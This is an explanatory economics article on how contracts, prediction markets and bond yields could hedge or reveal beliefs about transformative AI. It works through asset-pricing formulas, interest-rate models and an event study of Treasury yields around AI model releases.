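# Financial instruments for hedging or pricing transformative AI risk

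## What could a financial contract do about transformative AI?

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes economic growth, living standards or human survival on a lasting, economy-wide scale. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) uses the term similarly, for AI with a large and sustained effect on living standards, mainly through what people can consume or through a danger to human existence. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a narrower term for AI that is about as capable as people across most mental work. It is defined by the AI's abilities rather than its effects on the economy and people.

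A financial contract is a promise to pay money, and the amount may depend on what happens. Bonds, shares, insurance policies and bets are all examples. A firm, worker or government that would lose money from some event can shift that loss to others by buying a contract that pays if the event happens. Economists call this hedging. Trading in these contracts also sets a price, from which outsiders can try to infer what traders with money at stake expect.

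In the U.S. Code's *Findings and purpose* (2023), Congress bases the public value of futures trading on "managing and assuming price risks" and on "discovering prices". The same two purposes come up in the dispute over prediction markets, which are exchanges where people trade event contracts. An event contract pays a fixed sum, usually one dollar, if a stated event happens. Gerlacher and Cohen (2026), in *Prediction markets*, describe these exchanges as a way to pool guesses about the future and add that their operators also advertise them as a place to hedge. State gambling regulators and attorneys general argue that the product is gambling.

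A contract can do either job, pricing a risk or hedging it, without doing the other. In February 2026, a market on whether Jeff Bezos would attend the Super Bowl closed on Kalshi, a federally licensed American exchange for event contracts, after 888,006 contracts had traded in a week. *Adverse Selection in Prediction Markets* (Bartlett and O'Hara, 2026) recounts how fraternity brothers of Bezos's stepson, who had heard about the family's plans, bought NO, and the price of YES fell from about 70 cents to 30. The price came to reflect private knowledge, but it is hard to think of anyone who had a loss to hedge. Metaculus, a website where volunteers forecast events such as the arrival of AGI, uses no money, so it can publish a belief but cannot compensate anybody.

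A privately negotiated insurance policy is the opposite case. It transfers a loss from one party to the other, but outsiders learn nothing because nobody publishes the premium. Even a public price can mislead if many of the buyers want protection. *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen 2026), which Chen generated with AI, models investors who buy AI shares in case a sudden leap in AI reduces their own consumption. These investors will pay a high price for the shares even if they don't think the leap is likely, so an outsider who read the price as confidence in AI profits would be partly wrong.

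### Five outcomes

What a hedge should pay for depends on what goes wrong, and the losers differ from one outcome to the next.

In an *investment bust*, AI disappoints, or its profits come too late for the people who financed it. This is the only one of the five outcomes in which AI isn't transformative, at least not on schedule. Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, put the capital spending of the five largest American technology firms at $380 billion in 2025, with forecasts of about double that for 2026. They argue that the firms risk bankruptcy unless their expected profits grow to match. Shareholders and lenders would lose first, followed by the firms' suppliers.

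*Displacement* is a loss of income by workers or owners whose role AI takes over, even if the economy as a whole is doing well. In Maresca's (2025) model in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, automation redirects labour income from workers to the people who control AI systems, and a household's share of that control depends on its wealth when the technology arrives. So people who live on wages and have saved little lose the most.

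A *large but bounded disaster* might be an attack on a power grid or an epidemic in which AI plays a part. It kills or ruins many people but leaves courts, banks and money working. The losses fall on the victims and on the insurers and governments that compensate them. Insurance suits this kind of disaster because survivors badly need money.

*Explosive growth* means output rising several times faster than it does now, and its losers are harder to identify. Who loses depends partly on interest rates. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, expect rates to rise, which would hurt holders of old long-dated bonds and borrowers who must refinance. But in a newer model by Maresca, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), growth rises from 2% to 11% a year while the rate on safe assets falls to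 near zero, which would hurt people who live on safe savings.

In *extinction* everyone loses, and nobody remains to pay or to collect.

These outcomes can overlap, and protection against one may be a bet against another. A pension fund that buys protection against an investment bust will usually lose its premium in a boom. A translator may be displaced and become poorer in a year of explosive economic growth. "AI risk" is therefore too vague to write into a contract.

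### The parts of a hedge

A simple drought contract has all the parts of a hedge. A farmer has a crop worth $50,000 that drought would destroy. The farmer, as buyer, pays a premium of $1,300 for one season of cover. An investor, the counterparty, promises to pay $50,000 if drought comes. They also need a trigger, the defined event or measurement that makes the contract pay. They agree that it pays if the rain gauge at the nearest weather station collects less than 100 millimetres between April and July.

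The farmer now faces two risks. The first is that the investor will not have the money, which is most likely in a season when every farm in the region claims at once. The investor can remove this risk by placing $50,000 in collateral with a third party at the start, so the farmer does not have to rely on anyone's solvency later. The second has no such fix. It is basis risk, the risk that a hedge's payout does not match the holder's actual loss. A thunderstorm may fill the gauge but miss the farm, leaving the farmer with a dead crop and no payment. The contract would also pay in a year when the gauge stayed dry but the crop survived.

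A catastrophe bond for Jamaica paid nothing after one hurricane and paid in full after another. The World Bank issued the bond in 2024. Investors in such a bond put up money that serves as collateral. They earn high interest but lose some or all of that money if a defined disaster happens. The trigger for Jamaica's bond was a hurricane's central air pressure along its path. When Hurricane Beryl struck in 2024, the authorities declared the whole island a disaster area, but the bond paid nothing because the pressure had not fallen to the required level (Fortune, *Hurricane Beryl didn’t trigger a catastrophe bond*, 2024). Insurance Journal (2025) called it a narrow miss. After Hurricane Melissa in October 2025, an outside calculation agent, AIR Worldwide, found that the storm met the trigger, and the World Bank (2025) announced the full payout of $150 million.

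Jamaica still thought the hedge was worth having after a severe case of basis risk, and it bought more cover. According to the World Bank's *Third Catastrophe Bond for Jamaica* (2026), the replacement bond, issued in May 2026, provides $200 million over four hurricane seasons. But both sides of a hurricane contract accept barometer readings, and there is no comparable measure yet for displacement.

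### What sets the price

If drought strikes the farm one year in fifty, the contract pays out an average of $1,000 a year and costs the farmer $1,300. Paying the extra $300 is sensible, and the reason matters whenever anyone tries to infer a probability from a price.

Cochrane, in *Consumption-Based Model and Overview*, the opening chapter of a finance textbook, starts from an investor deciding whether to buy a little more of some asset. The purchase costs *p* today, and the investor feels the loss as *p* times the marginal utility of consumption now, that is, the benefit of one more unit of it. Next year the asset pays *x*, an uncertain amount, and the investor values it at next year's marginal utility, scaled down by a factor β for impatience. The investor goes on buying until the loss equals the average gain:

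*p* × u′(c now) = E[ β × u′(c next year) × *x* ]

Here u′ is marginal utility, c is consumption, and E means the average over all possible futures, weighted by their probabilities. Dividing through by today's marginal utility gives the rule behind nearly all asset pricing:

*p* = E(*m* × *x*), where *m* = β × u′(c next year) / u′(c now)

The stochastic discount factor, *m*, is the value today of one extra unit of consumption in a given future situation, relative to one now. It is high in bad times, when people have little and an extra dollar helps them a lot, and low in good times. An asset's price is the expected value of *m* times its payoff. Andrews and Farboodi point out that this rule requires only the absence of arbitrage, meaning that nobody can make a profit without either putting in money or risking a loss. The rule holds even in incomplete markets, where people cannot trade or insure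 some risks, although more than one *m* may then fit the same prices.

Suppose that next year consumption has a one in ten chance of falling by a fifth, a one in ten chance of rising by a quarter, and otherwise stays the same. Let β be 0.96, and let marginal utility be inversely proportional to the square of consumption, which corresponds to the risk-aversion coefficient of two that Andrews and Farboodi also assume. There are three contracts, one for each outcome, and each pays one dollar of constant purchasing power if its outcome occurs.

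| Future | Probability | Consumption (today = 100) | *m* | Price of the contract | Price as a share of a sure dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slump | 10% | 80 | 1.50 | 15.0 cents | 15.3% |
| No change | 80% | 100 | 0.96 | 76.8 cents | 78.4% |
| Boom | 10% | 125 | 0.61 | 6.1 cents | 6.3% |
| All three together | 100% | | | 97.9 cents | 100% |

The slump contract costs about two and a half times as much as the boom contract, though each has the same chance of paying the same dollar. The slump contract's buyer expects to lose five cents but buys it anyway, as the farmer did. Cochrane gives the example of fire insurance, which pays out when the house has burned down, so people happily pay more for it than its expected payoff discounted at the safe interest rate.

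The last column shows what economists call market-based or risk-neutral probabilities. They add up to 100% and look like forecasts, but in the example the true chance of a slump is 10% and the market-based figure is 15%. Feldman, Heinecke and colleagues (2016), in *Market-Based Expectations as a Tool for Policymakers*, see this difference as an advantage. They argue that a policymaker who wants to weigh costs and benefits as households do should use the market-based number, because it includes how much households dread each future. In *Market-Based Probabilities*, they give the example of a 20% fall in property prices that has a larger market-based probability than a 20% rise, because investors today place a higher value on a dollar received if prices fall. The number alone doesn't show whether investors think the fall is more likely or just fear it more. That is an obstacle for someone who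 wants a forecast, since nobody observes *m* directly.

The price of a contract on AI can differ from the probability of the event, and even the direction of the error is uncertain. For a contract that pays a dollar if AGI arrives by some date, buyers who expect AGI to bring displacement will pay more than the probability, because they will badly want the dollar when it comes. Buyers who expect abundance will pay less, because they will hardly need it. The dollar is worth nothing to buyers who expect extinction, however sure they are that AGI will arrive. A price of 30 cents is therefore compatible with quite different beliefs about when AGI will arrive.

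Prices also have simpler distortions. Bartlett and O'Hara studied 41.6 million Kalshi trades and found that, on questions about a single company or person, buyers of YES overpaid at every price level relative to how often the events happened. *Makers and Takers* (Bürgi, Deng and Whelan, 2026) examined more than 300,000 Kalshi contracts and found that prices were informative and became more accurate as closing approached. But they showed a favourite–longshot bias, meaning that bettors overpaid for unlikely outcomes and underpaid for likely ones. A long wait for payment also lowers prices. A buyer who could earn 4% a year elsewhere should pay only about 68 cents for a dollar that is certain to arrive in ten years, unless the exchange pays interest in the meantime. This discount matters much more for a contract on AGI, which could take years to pay out, than for one on a football match.

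### Real interest rates and bond yields

A payoff of one dollar whatever happens avoids part of this trouble. In the example, a buyer of all three contracts pays 97.9 cents for a guaranteed dollar next year and so earns 2.1%. Because the dollar has constant purchasing power, this is a real interest rate, meaning the rate after inflation.

Ordinary government bonds promise fixed sums, which lose value as prices rise. The US Treasury also sells Treasury Inflation-Protected Securities, or TIPS, whose yield is a real interest rate. Their principal rises and falls with the consumer price index, and at maturity the Treasury pays the original or the adjusted principal, whichever is greater, according to FRED's *10-Year 0-1/8% Treasury Inflation-Indexed Note, Due 7/15/2026*. If prices rise by 3%, a principal of $1,000 becomes $1,030, and the holder earns interest on the larger sum. Tipswatch's *10-year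 TIPS auction gets real yield of 2.438%* (2026) reports that yield for the auction of 23 July 2026.

A bond's yield rises when its price falls, because the yield is the annual return a buyer earns by paying today's price and holding the bond to the end, and the promised payments do not change. A buyer who wants 2.438% a year will pay $78.59 for a bond that makes a single payment of $100 of constant purchasing power in ten years. If buyers come to want one percentage point more (100 basis points), they will pay only $71.32, and anyone who bought at the old price has lost about 9%. The loss on a thirty-year bond of the same kind would be about a quarter.

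A safe bond pays one in every future, so under the pricing rule its price is the average of *m*. When that price moves, investors have changed their minds about how much they will value money in the future. A share price can also move because investors expect different profits, and the price alone does not show which reason caused the move. Andrews and Farboodi therefore look for beliefs about transformative AI mainly in US government bonds, which have no direct connection with any AI company.

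## Why would transformative AI change interest rates?

People save mostly for times when they expect to need money more than they do now. Someone who expects to be far richer or dead in ten years therefore has little reason to save. If enough people save less for either reason, borrowers compete for a smaller pool of money and the real interest rate rises. In a January 2023 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argued that transformative AI would bring either enormous growth or a risk of extinction, so investors who expected it would push real rates up in both cases. Because long-term real rates were low at the time, they concluded that markets either did not expect transformative AI for decades or were badly wrong.

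In the post they claimed that this held under every mainstream economic model, but they have since narrowed the claim. In November 2023 Chow and colleagues turned the post into an academic paper, which lists some models where fast growth leaves the rate unchanged. Andrews and Farboodi point to an appendix in the June 2026 version with models where yields stay flat or fall. The paper has kept its central argument. In the abstract of the December 2024 version, reposted by Climateer Investing (2025), either possibility still predicts "a large increase in long-term real interest rates". The abstract attributes this to consumption smoothing, people's preference for a steady standard of living over time.

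### The formula for the real rate

Since a safe bond costs the average of the stochastic discount factor *m*, the real rate depends on what goes into *m*. Suppose that *m* for next year has three factors:

*m* = e^(−ρ) × (C next year ÷ C now)^(−γ) × *s*

Here e is the base of natural logarithms, about 2.718. ρ measures impatience. People with a ρ of 1% value next year's satisfaction at about 99% of this year's. C is consumption, and γ measures how quickly an extra dollar loses its value as people get richer. Doubling a person's consumption halves the value of an extra dollar if γ is 1, and cuts it to a quarter if γ is 2. The last factor, *s*, is 1 if humanity survives the year and 0 if it does not, because money has no value to people who have died.

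The bond's price comes from averaging each factor. Impatience is the same in every future. Survival averages 1 − δ, where δ is the yearly risk of extinction, and for small risks this is close to e^(−δ). Suppose also that the growth rate of consumption, measured in logarithms, follows a bell curve with average g and standard deviation σ. The growth factor then averages e^(−γg + ½γ²σ²). If growth and survival are independent of each other, the averages multiply:

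price = e^(−(ρ + δ + γg − ½γ²σ²))

A bond that pays one unit in a year and yields *r* costs e^(−*r*), so

*r* = ρ + δ + γg − ½γ²σ²

Lenders ask for ρ as compensation for waiting and δ for the risk that they won't be there to collect. Each percentage point of yearly extinction risk adds one point to the rate. They ask for γg because they lend when they are relatively poor and are repaid when they are relatively rich. The uncertainty term has a minus sign because an extra dollar is worth much more to a person in a bad year and only somewhat less in a good one. A wider range of good and bad outcomes therefore raises the average value of a future dollar, so people save more and lenders accept a lower rate.

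| Case | ρ | δ | γ | g | σ | Real rate *r* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary growth | 1% | 0 | 1 | 2% | 0 | 3% |
| Explosive growth | 1% | 0 | 1 | 30% | 0 | 31% |
| Ordinary growth, higher γ | 1% | 0 | 2 | 2% | 0 | 5% |
| Explosive growth, higher γ | 1% | 0 | 2 | 30% | 0 | 61% |
| Ordinary growth, some extinction risk | 1% | 2% | 1 | 2% | 0 | 5% |
| Ordinary growth, very uncertain | 1% | 0 | 2 | 2% | 20% | −3% |
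| Explosive growth, very uncertain | 1% | 0 | 2 | 30% | 20% | 53% |

Chow and colleagues gave the example of a jump from 3% to 31% in the forum post, and noted that real rates in their data had never gone above 5%. Uncertainty about growth can offset the effect of faster growth, but only if it is extreme. With γ at 2, the standard deviation of growth would have to be about 53 percentage points a year to cancel the effect of growth rising from 2% to 30%.

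The formula describes a single household that represents everyone. In the 2023 paper, Chow and colleagues also examined models in which people cannot insure their incomes, or in which young and old generations overlap. In the simplest version with uninsured incomes, people save more in case their income falls. This lowers the interest rate by a constant amount, but the rate responds to growth as strongly as it does in the formula.

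### When nobody knows the date

Nobody is certain of 30% growth next year. What investors may have is some probability that AI will transform the economy before a given date, and a long bond turns that probability into a fairly small number. Suppose that with probability *p* money becomes worthless at some point before year T, and that otherwise life goes on as it would have. A bond that pays in year T is then useful only with probability 1 − *p*, so its price falls to 1 − *p* times what it was, and its yield rises by about

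−ln(1 − *p*) ÷ T

A bond that pays $100 of constant purchasing power in thirty years costs $55.21 at a real yield of 2%. If buyers come to believe there is a 20% chance that extinction or limitless plenty will make the money worthless by then, they will pay only $44.17, which raises the yield by about three quarters of a percentage point, to about 2.8%.

| Probability that money becomes worthless | Rise in ten-year yield | Rise in thirty-year yield |
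|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 points | 0.4 points |
| 20% | 2.2 points | 0.7 points |
| 50% | 6.9 points | 2.3 points |

In the forum post, Chow and colleagues did a fuller version of this calculation. They smoothed forecasts by Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the funder Open Philanthropy, into a 2% yearly chance of transformative AI until 2030, 3% through 2036 and 4% after that. They assumed that, on arrival, AI would have a 15% chance of ending the world and an 85% chance of raising growth to 30% a year. This gave a thirty-year real interest rate of 5.9%, compared with 2.8% with no prospect of transformative AI. When they lowered the chance of arrival by 2043 from 45% to 10%, the increase in the rate shrank from about three percentage points to half a point.

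A 50% chance of arrival within five years, with the same yearly chance afterwards, added 13.0 percentage points to the rate, and a 50% chance within ten years added 6.5. These scenarios imply yearly chances of about 13% and 6.7%. The results are close to those figures because a constant yearly chance that money will lose its value enters the rate formula in the same way as δ.

### Why extinction and abundance look alike

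That last step treats a boom like a death because bondholders would have almost as little use for the payment after a boom as if they had died. After ten years of 30% growth, people consume nearly fourteen times as much as they did at the start. An extra dollar is then worth about a fourteenth of what it was if γ is 1, and about a 190th if γ is 2. In the forum calculation, raising the chance of a misaligned, lethal AI from 0% to 100% therefore raised the thirty-year rate only from 5.8% to 6.3%. The rate still rises slightly because a boom that starts in year 28 has not yet made anyone very rich by year 30.

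Andrews and Farboodi derive the limiting case. They suppose that after some random date people's welfare no longer depends on what assets they own, either because everyone is dead or because everyone has all they could want. From that date *m* is zero. This possibility affects a bond's yield only through the chance that the date arrives before the bond pays out. An investor who expects extinction and one who expects abundance would therefore sell the bond at the same price if they thought that chance was the same.

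They also describe a way to isolate this part of a price movement. If two assets pay out on the same date, both are worthless in every future where *m* is zero, so the ratio of their prices depends only on the remaining futures. A change in the ratio therefore reflects something other than a change in the chance that money becomes worthless. But the ratio cannot distinguish extinction from abundance, because money is worthless in both and neither affects the ratio.

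The risk of a disaster that leaves survivors poorer lowers interest rates, because a dollar will be worth more to them. With γ at 2, a 20% chance that consumption will have halved in thirty years lowers the thirty-year yield by about 1.6 percentage points, about twice as much as a 20% chance of extinction raises it.

### Growth and real rates across countries

Chow and colleagues tested the growth half of the argument. They compared real yields on inflation-linked bonds in the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada with each country's economic growth over the following years, up to twenty years ahead where they had the data. Higher yields were associated with faster growth later. They call this evidence only suggestive, because the periods overlap and the four economies tend to rise and fall together.

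Their larger test used surveys of professional forecasters' ten-year expectations for 89 countries. They compared expected growth with ten-year real rates, after subtracting an estimate of government default risk. One extra percentage point of expected growth was associated with 0.60 to 0.65 points of extra yield on inflation-linked bonds, but only 0.19 on ordinary bonds, where they had to subtract the forecasters' expected inflation. They put more trust in comparisons of changes over time, because these are less sensitive to errors in measuring the level. Across all the regressions, an extra point of expected growth was associated with a real rate 0.2 to 1 point higher, with an average of 0.53.

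That average is an estimate of γ. If it held for transformative AI, a move from 2% to 30% growth would raise real rates by about 15 percentage points instead of the 28 in the forum example. This applies the estimate far outside the conditions it came from. Even in ordinary times, changes in expected growth accounted for at most a tenth of the variation in changes in real rates.

Several earlier studies had found a weak or even negative link between growth and real interest rates. Chow and colleagues give two reasons. First, when a central bank raises rates to fight inflation, growth slows for a few years, so expected growth pushes rates up only over longer periods. Second, earlier researchers had estimated expected inflation from past inflation. In September 2023, that method would have put expected American inflation for the coming year at 3.7%, when professional forecasters expected 2.7%,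 making the estimated real rate one percentage point too low.

The evidence for causation is thinner. The November 2023 paper describes a planned but unfinished test that uses announcements of new patents as the source of surprises about growth. The abstract of the December 2024 version claims that growth expectations cause higher rates. Andrews and Farboodi, working from the June 2026 version, describe its evidence as a positive correlation.

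The size of the estimate limits what anybody can infer from yields. In the Mercatus Center interview *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), recorded in March, Halperin calls the method a gut check. He thinks growth of 10% or 30% would push rates up unmistakably, but growth of 5% would be hard to detect. With γ at 0.53, a rise in growth from 2% to 5% adds about 1.6 percentage points to rates, and he says long rates have already risen by three or four points since the pandemic, probably because of monetary policy. He also describes a second upward force on rates, as firms borrow heavily to build data centres and so increase the demand for savings while consumers reduce the supply.

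Policymakers disagree even on whether AI raises or lowers r\*, the interest rate at which the economy is in balance. *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r\*?* (Christensen and Rudebusch, 2026) describes this disagreement within the Federal Reserve.

### Better goods

The economist Tyler Cowen has a "Third Law" that all propositions about real interest rates are wrong. Chow and colleagues quote it and blame bad measurement, which they think inflation-linked bonds largely fix. Nicholas Decker makes a more specific objection in *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?*, published on Cowen's blog, Marginal Revolution. He argues that growth means better things as well as more things. If goods keep their price and improve greatly in quality, a dollar buys more satisfaction later than it does now. People would then want to save more, so falling interest rates could be a sign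 that AGI is coming.

Whether this works depends on γ. Suppose that everything a person buys gets better by 10% a year and the price index doesn't capture the improvement. (If it did, the improvement would count as growth.) Each dollar then buys something better, but the person is also better off and less eager for more. Under the formula's assumptions, the two effects cancel exactly when γ is 1. The real rate rises by 10 points if γ is 2, so Decker would be wrong, and falls by 4.7 points if γ is 0.53, the cross-country average.

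Decker's argument is stronger for goods that do not exist yet. An extra dollar adds little to a rich person's well-being today, but it would add more if money could buy extra years of healthy life. Chow and colleagues accept this point and cite the economist Philip Trammell's work, in which a steady supply of new goods keeps an extra dollar valuable however rich people become. They accept a similar exception for people who care only about how much they consume relative to others, since growth that lifts everybody equally would leave them no more satisfied. In either case, expected abundance would not change interest rates, but expected extinction still would. Higher yields would then indicate a greater risk of extinction, whereas in the standard model they could also indicate abundance.

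### People who expect doom

People who expect the world to end would not necessarily borrow more. Chow and colleagues imagine someone who believes there is a 50% chance that humanity will be extinct within a year, and who will otherwise have the same income as now. At zero interest, borrowing $10 costs this person $5 on average, and borrowing stays attractive until the interest rate reaches 100%. But the debt comes due only if the borrower survives, so a prudent person may plan only for the futures in which they are alive. Lenders also want evidence that they will be repaid.

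The calculation already accounts for the pain of repaying, but not for people who ignore futures in which humanity goes extinct. If all investors ignored them, bonds would trade as if δ were zero and yields would not reflect any fear of extinction. The argument only requires people with savings to spend a little more and lend a little less, not a wave of reckless borrowing. According to Chow and colleagues, ordinary households don't have to think about extinction at all, provided that the people who trade in financial markets do.

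Most evidence that mortality affects saving comes from studies of individuals. When a new AIDS treatment lengthened lives in Malawi, people there saved more and spent more on education. In an experiment there, people invested more in farming and livestock after researchers corrected their overly pessimistic beliefs about how long they would live. Americans who learned early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. An abstract probability of extinction may affect people less than a danger that a clinic or a researcher has explained to them. However, extinction would also remove a reason to save that these people still had, which was to leave money to their children.

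The evidence on how risks to everybody affect saving is poor. The closest comparison is the fear of nuclear war. In an earlier forum post, Chow and colleagues wrote that people who thought nuclear war more likely saved less. But their paper reports surveys and American savings data that point to more saving, and a comparison of 19 rich countries that points to less.

### Precautionary saving

People also save because they are afraid of becoming poor, and AI could make many of them poor. Suppose a household sees a 30% chance that AI will multiply its consumption by ten over the next ten years, a 10% chance that AI will cut it in half, and a 60% chance of no change. With γ at 2, an extra dollar would be worth a hundredth of what it is worth now in the boom and four times as much in the slump. The average is 0.3 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 4 + 0.6 × 1, or 1.003 times what it is worth now, so the ten-year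 rate hardly moves, even though the household's consumption rises to 3.65 times its current level on average.

To allow for a bad outcome, Chow and colleagues added a 20% chance that the economy stops growing by 2053 to the forum calculation. The thirty-year rate still rose by 2.1 percentage points, instead of about three. Stagnation doesn't reduce people's incomes, and the effect on rates would be larger only if people expected to lose a good part of theirs. Displacement could lead people to expect such losses even while the economy as a whole is booming.

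The post also answers this objection, arguing that investors influence asset prices roughly in proportion to their wealth, so if a small elite expects to become extremely rich, its reluctance to save will set the interest rate. The post adds that the economy could not grow at 30% a year without most people benefiting.

### Maresca's two models

Caleb Maresca has built one model in which AI pushes interest rates much higher than Chow and colleagues expected, and another in which AI lowers them. The two models differ mainly in who can own the machines.

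Maresca's 2025 model leaves out extinction. Households compete for shares of the AI workers, and each household's share depends on how much capital it owns when AI arrives, not counting bonds. A household could therefore get a larger share by borrowing in the bond market to buy capital, so the interest rate has to rise until no household wants to do this. Maresca solves the model for two forecasts of when AI will arrive, and compares this competition with a case where households receive equal shares whatever they own.

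| Forecast of AI's arrival | One-year rate, no race | One-year rate, race | Thirty-year rate, no race | Thirty-year rate, race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra | 3.05% | 9.85% | 7.21% | 12.22% |
| Metaculus | 3.07% | 16.34% | 5.66% | 12.47% |

Without the race, only the growth half of the original argument applies, and it raises only long rates, since AI is unlikely to arrive within the year. The race raises the one-year rate as well, because nobody wants to be holding bonds if AI comes early. Rates rise even though people save more, whereas in the mechanism Chow and colleagues described, they rise because people save less. At the start, households save about 80% of everything the economy produces, but because they are identical and save the same amount, none of them gains on the others. Maresca admits that this savings rate is extreme, and no real economy comes near it. The 16% interest rate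 depends on that behaviour, so it is better evidence that the race raises rates than of how much it raises them.

In the 2026 model, whose abstract appeared on Marginal Revolution, households differ. Blockworks' *AI could send interest rates higher* quotes its explanation that workers who live on wages and cannot buy risky assets save more "in a desperate bid to preserve purchasing power". Their savings go into safe bonds, so the safe rate falls to nearly zero even as growth reaches 11%. The equity premium, the extra return on shares over safe bonds, widens from 6% to over 20%. The same formula explains the low rate if g is the growth of the bond buyer's own consumption rather than the whole economy's. With ρ at 1% and γ at 2, a worker who expects to consume 0.5% less each year will lend at 0%.

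Andrews and Farboodi's argument counters the claim that the rich set the rate. They argue that the people who gain from AI hold shares, while the people whose demand sets the price of safe bonds may lose. They also cite a model by the economist Ricardo Caballero in which rates fall without anybody becoming poorer. In the model, rich households save a larger share of what they have, so when AI makes them richer, demand for safe assets rises.

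Maresca does not think his newer result refutes the older one, and writes that the two papers "bracket the range of theoretical possibilities". Bond yields before AI arrives would be quite different in the two models. In the race, even a one-year bond pays roughly 10% or more. In the model with excluded workers, yields at every maturity fall only slightly, even if AI spreads very fast, and bond traders could easily miss the change.

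## What have bond yields done as AI has advanced?

In early December 2026 the real yield on ten-year US government bonds was about one percentage point higher than a year before. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish would expect real yields to rise if investors were coming to believe in transformative AI. But economists have mostly found that yields fall when new AI models come out.

### Yields around model releases

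An event study measures how prices move around the dates when news arrives. Andrews and Farboodi's study uses the dates when Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI released major new versions of their main AI models, from ChatGPT in November 2022 to GPT-5.2 in December 2025. There were 31 releases on 30 dates, because GPT-4 and the first Claude model came out on the same day. They chose releases because investors can learn from a new model how fast AI is improving, and because a release has less to do with a company's finances than an earnings report does.

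Treasury yields fell around these release dates, on average by more than ten basis points at some maturities, and were still lower six weeks later. The fall began ten to fifteen trading days before the release. One possible reason is that some outsiders get a model early. METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, had GPT-4.5 seven days before the public did. Andrews and Farboodi therefore measure yields from 30 trading days before each release to 30 trading days after it.

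These windows overlap heavily, since thirty windows of 61 trading days make 1,830 days and the whole period has only about 800. For example, OpenAI released GPT-4.5 on 27 February 2025, the third trading day after Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Andrews and Farboodi use a regression to separate the overlapping effects. It estimates one effect for each of the 61 days in a window, and treats the change in a yield on any day as the sum of the effects from every window that includes that day. Adding up the 61 estimates gives the estimated total change around a release. The method works only if every release moves yields in the same way. They call it an imperfect solution that is better than ignoring the overlap.

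Many other things moved bond yields in those three years, so they tested how often a fall of this size would occur by chance. They drew 5,000 sets of random trading dates, with the same number in each calendar year as the real releases, and ran the regression on every set. If releases have nothing to do with yields, the real dates should look like one more random set. In another placebo test, they kept the real dates and shifted the yield data by up to 199 trading days in either direction. This preserves the gaps between releases, which may not be random because a lab may rush out a model after a rival releases one. The test needs 199 trading days of data after the last release, so they had to leave out releases after 7 July 2025.

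They also had to allow for the number of things they were testing. They examined twelve yields, seven on ordinary Treasury bonds and five on TIPS, and anybody who runs twelve tests has a fair chance of finding something by luck. For the ten-year Treasury bond, measured from 15 days before a release to 15 days after, the random-date test gives a p-value below 0.01. This means that if releases had no effect, a change that extreme would occur less than one time in a hundred. After the correction, the p-values for all twelve yields together are less impressive:

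| Placebo test | Days either side of release | All 30 release dates | 17 "faster" dates | 13 "slower" dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random dates | 15 | 0.039 | 0.007 | 0.976 |
| Random dates | 30 | 0.132 | 0.040 | 0.744 |
| Shifted yields | 15 | 0.080 | 0.030 | 1.000 |
| Shifted yields | 30 | 0.150 | 0.120 | 1.000 |

Only one of the four results for all releases is significant at the 0.05 level (p = 0.039). It uses the shorter window, although Andrews and Farboodi say they prefer the longer one. They argue for the shorter window partly because they found that most of the movement happened inside it, which is a reason to be a little more sceptical of the result.

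The split between "faster" and "slower" dates is better evidence. Andrews and Farboodi sorted the releases by whether the median Metaculus forecast for the arrival of AGI moved earlier ("faster", 17 releases) or later ("slower", 13 releases). Yields fell clearly around the "faster" dates and fell less, if at all, around the "slower" ones. In the 15-day window, larger moves towards an earlier arrival came with larger falls in the ten-year real yield (a correlation of 0.61). In the 30-day window the correlation is only 0.22 and could easily be due to chance.

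A few coincidences could still distort a sample this small. For example, Silicon Valley Bank collapsed four days before OpenAI released GPT-4. Andrews and Farboodi removed every possible set of one, two or three dates and found that the "faster" result never changed direction, though it was no longer statistically significant without some sets of two or three. They also replaced the random dates with the dates of Federal Reserve meetings, inflation and jobs reports, Treasury auctions and technology conferences, in case the labs time their releases around such events. The result still held at long maturities.

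It remains odd that yields did not rise around the disappointing releases. Andrews and Farboodi suggest that these releases weren't really disappointing. On another Metaculus question, whether human-level AI will exist before 2040, the forecast probability rose even around the "slower" dates, by 0.5 percentage points on average, compared with 1.3 around the "faster" ones.

### How far beliefs would have to move

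In the formula for the real rate, *r* = ρ + δ + γg − ½γ²σ², a yield can fall because investors expect slower growth (g), see a smaller yearly chance that money will become worthless (δ), or are more uncertain about growth (σ). Andrews and Farboodi isolate the effect of uncertainty by comparing interest rates for near and distant years. If investors are unsure about a growth rate that will last for decades, they are more unsure about living standards in twenty years than in ten, because the error compounds. Greater uncertainty should therefore lower interest rates most for distant years.

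To check this, they used forward rates, the interest rates that today's bond prices imply for lending that starts at a future date. The average release lowered real forward rates for lending that starts ten years from now by 0.098 percentage points, and any larger fall for more distant years could be due to chance. That leaves growth and δ as possible explanations. If only expected growth changed, and γ is 2, the average release lowered expected annual consumption growth by 0.049 percentage points. If only δ changed, it lowered the expected yearly probability of extinction or limitless abundance by 0.098 points.

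Over 30 releases, these changes add up to 1.47 points of growth or 2.93 points of yearly probability. The second figure is very hard to believe. A probability cannot fall below zero, so investors in late 2022 would have had to put the yearly chance at 2.93% or more, which is at least 59% over thirty years. They would then have abandoned nearly all of that belief during the three years when AI improved fastest. Andrews and Farboodi acknowledge that the estimates may seem surprisingly large and that the model's assumptions are implausible.

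They have separate evidence that δ can't be the whole explanation. A change in δ alone would not move the price of an ordinary Treasury bond relative to that of an inflation-protected one (TIPS) maturing on the same day. But around model releases, ordinary bonds with maturities of nine years or more gained value relative to TIPS, which suggests that investors also came to expect lower inflation in the long run.

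### Why good news about AI might lower yields

Taken at face value, the formula implies that investors expect AI to slow consumption growth. Farboodi told MIT Sloan that the reason was unclear but that investors seemed to see some risk, and she mentioned labour market disruption. Displacement could lower yields without making the average person poorer, as in Maresca's newer model, where the workers who buy safe bonds lose while shareholders gain. The extra saving by the rich in Caballero's model would also lower yields.

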